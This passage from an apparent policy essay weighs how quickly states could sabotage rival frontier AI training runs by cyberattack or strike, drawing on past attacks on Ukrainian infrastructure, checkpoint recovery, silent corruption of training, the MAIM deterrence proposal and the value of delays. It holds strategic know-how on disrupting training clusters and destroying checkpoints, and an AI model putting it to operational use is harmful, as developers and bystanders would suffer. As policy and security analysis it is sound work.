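Partial access also helps. A state that is inside the developer's office network but has not reached the computers that control the training needs roughly as long as the final stage of earlier attacks. That stage took at most 16 days in the 2016 Ukrainian blackout and probably between 12 days and six weeks at Kyivstar. Both fit within the 56-day window, although the 2016 attackers had built their tool beforehand.

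Hackers can also begin before their leaders decide whether to attack. If they start work on the day they detect the run, the 14 days of deliberation no longer delay them, and the window grows from 56 days to 70. If they target the company instead of a particular run, they can begin years earlier. A leading developer trains one large model after another, so access that comes too late for this year's model may still be useful against the next. But by then the developer may have moved to a new data centre or replaced the software that the hackers had studied.

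### How a training cluster differs from a power grid

As a target, the cluster of connected chips that trains a model differs from a power grid or a telephone network mainly because the developer regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on whether states could deter one another by sabotaging AI projects, argues that an attack on the training itself would at most undo some of the developer's progress. Developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining and can return to a version from before the sabotage.

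An attack delays a training run by roughly the time since the last undamaged checkpoint plus the time needed for repairs. If a developer saves a checkpoint every six hours and takes ten days to clean its systems and restart, the delay is a little over ten days, whether the attack comes on day 30 or day 90. The developer still ends up with the same model, whereas a ten-day blackout would be a disaster for the people living through it even if the power company then recovered completely.

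Developers are used to restarting training runs. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log of training an earlier model, OPT, on 128 machines, where so much broke that training could not run for more than a day or two at a time. Frequent breakdowns could also hide an attack, as they did at Natanz, if the sabotage looked like faulty hardware. Each breakdown would still set the developer back only a little, so the attackers would have to cause many of them and keep their access throughout.

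A checkpoint also lets the developer continue somewhere else. Sevilla and colleagues describe stopping a run, saving its state and resuming it on different hardware. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, say a developer could move a run to another site after an attack. Epoch AI suggests that developers may spread training across more clusters anyway. An attacker would then have more sites to study, as Sandworm did with three Ukrainian power companies in 2015. But if the sites have to exchange results continuously, stopping one may stop the whole run until the developer can rearrange the work.

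Disrupting a cluster reserved for training is less likely to hurt bystanders than attacking a power or telephone network, because no customers lose those services when the cluster stops. The risk to bystanders would rise if the attackers went through the local grid, or through a cloud company whose other customers shared the equipment. A blackout is visible to everyone, but a developer could keep an interruption to training secret, so the attacking government might not know whether it had succeeded or needed to strike again.

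Security may also be far better than in the fast cases, where attackers often got in through default passwords and outdated servers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, called security at most AI companies "remarkably lax". But Amodei said that one of the two main reasons for Anthropic's delay was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Measures that keep thieves away from the weights should also make it harder to reach the systems that do the training. The companies can also use their newest models for defence before anyone else can attack with them.

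*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the vulnerability of large, possibly state-backed AI projects as an open question. No state is publicly known to have disrupted a frontier training run, so there is no lead time to measure. An estimate based on attacks on badly defended companies is probably too low.

### Stopping, ending or spoiling a run

The aim of an attack affects its lead time, and stopping a run for a few days takes the least preparation. An intruder with administrators' passwords could wipe the servers that assign work to the chips, much as the Kyivstar hackers wiped the company's virtual servers. Such an attack mostly involves ordinary computers, so a reasonable starting estimate is the two or three months typical of a weakly defended office network, or longer if security is better.

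Ending a run is much harder, because the attackers have to destroy every usable checkpoint, including any that the developer keeps offline or at another company. Ukraine's election commission recovered within a day in 2014 because the hackers had overlooked its backups. The attackers would also want to wait until near the end of the run, when the developer would lose the most work, and a technical delay of a week or two could then let the run finish before they struck.

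They could instead try to destroy the chips, but MIRI expects this to cause a slowdown at most, since even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The chips may be of several kinds and belong to several organisations, and staff who noticed the damage could turn off the power.

To spoil a run silently, an attacker would have to alter the calculations so that the model turned out worse without any visible fault. The tool fast16 did something similar to engineering simulations. Checkpoints don't protect against a silent attack, because a developer that has noticed nothing has no reason to go back to one. If the developer discovered the sabotage after 40 days, every checkpoint from that period would be suspect, and it could lose all 40 days of training as well as the time it took to find the cause.

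Sabotaging the model during training probably has the longest lead time. The attackers would need to know the developer's training software, which may change between runs, and have a similar cluster for testing. Developers watch performance, so the more the sabotage harms the model, the sooner someone is likely to investigate. A slight loss of quality might pass unnoticed, but it might also make no difference to what the model can do.

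### Threatening sabotage to deter a rival

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states could restrain one another by threatening this kind of attack. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone possessed it could dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and each state would hold back because it expected this. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on the power supply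 for training. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such an arrangement could be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

MIRI doubts that either condition would hold. It mainly objects that the proposal sets no clear line that a rival could monitor, because AI abilities improve gradually and even the developers cannot predict them well. MIRI also thinks that sabotage would probably delay a project without preventing it, which may not deter a government that believes it is competing for world dominance. The essay describes role-played crises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. Espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes had not halted AI development in any exercise its author had seen, though he calls this a limited sample. MIRI would rather have governments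 draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where monitoring is easier.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a cyberattack on an AI project makes a poor threat because nobody knows whether it would succeed, whereas a nuclear strike is almost sure to devastate its target. Attacking is also risky, because American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer an American lead in AI to that risk.

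Political scientists at RAND, an American research institute, argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it has little to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply to critics and answer that the threat of attack would still be useful. A state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

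Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that one line that should trigger sabotage is the point when AI systems take over AI research entirely. MIRI thinks a rival could not react any later than this, and notes that some people expect progress from then on to be too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt".

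The record of past operations supports that reply only for states that prepare in advance. "Months" could mean two or eight, and two would probably be too few for a state starting from nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to assume preparation, writing that a military cyber command needs little excuse to develop attacks on a rival's data centres, since preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is its job even when the stakes are low. If states do prepare, the relevant figure is an order time, and a few weeks could be enough.

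However, using such access to deter a rival makes it harder to keep. A threat works only if the rival believes it, and a government that proves it has a foothold in the rival's cluster also shows the rival what to look for. Displaying a missile, by contrast, doesn't make it less dangerous. The government could instead cite its hackers' general abilities and past successes, but those are weaker evidence that it could stop this particular training run.

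*Against racing to AGI* argues that better security could also create a problem, because if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Companies would find this difficult because they also have to keep out thieves, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could instead protect its projects and promise massive retaliation. A defender of the proposal, replying under their article, accepted that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make it less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thought neither was yet a serious problem while security was so poor and frontier data centres so few.

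### What a delay is worth

Anthropic's pause gives some idea of how much losing a month or two matters. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to handle the dangers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

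The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the pause. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took up about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, and about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. A run that starts late can also use what researchers learn in the meantime. If methods improve 3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, six weeks of progress reduces the computation needed for the same result by about 12 percent.

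Delaying the use of new models in research would apparently matter more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to study a rule that a company must wait before letting each new AI model work on AI research. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. These waits recur with each new AI model, whereas Anthropic's pause happens once, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the computers used for research matter at least as much as the final run to a saboteur who wants to slow a rival's progress.

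Sabotage differs from the pause in several ways, most of which would make it more harmful to the developer. Anthropic chose its dates and could plan other work for its staff and chips, whereas an attack would come without warning and might disable the research systems as well as the run. Afterwards the developer would have to find out how the intruders got in and whether it could still trust its code. An interrupted run also resumes with its original method, so the developer doesn't get the benefit of starting later unless it restarts the run. An attack that stopped all of a company's research for six weeks could cause a delay of close to six weeks, but if it stopped only the run, two to three days is a better guide.

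Some effects of a successful attack would help the victim. A government might respond by giving its leading developer more money, more chips and military protection. A developer that had been careless about security would probably tighten it, making the next training run harder for the attackers to reach.

The value of a delay also depends on what the attacker wants. Two or three days are almost worthless to a government trying to prevent superintelligence, but a government that wants its own companies to catch up may value the delay more. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Both he and Lifland can be right, because Amodei was comparing companies with one another, while Lifland's figure concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive.

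### Physical attack

A state can disrupt a training run faster by attacking the data centre with drones or missiles. In March 2026, within about a month of the start of the war with Iran, drones struck data centres in the Gulf. Such an attacker needs to know where the building is and be able to reach it, but does not have to break into a network, learn the victim's software or stay hidden for weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres used for frontier training are too large and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily.

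Physical damage also takes longer to recover from than wiped servers, because restoring a checkpoint does not replace burnt-out chips. The developer could still resume the run elsewhere if it had a copy of the checkpoint and enough spare chips, so destroying one building might not end the run.

Bombing a data centre is an open attack on another country, and Wildeford and Delaney expect it to carry an even greater risk of escalation than a cyberattack. A government at peace might accept months of preparation for a cyberattack to avoid that added risk, but it has much less reason to wait once the two countries are at war.
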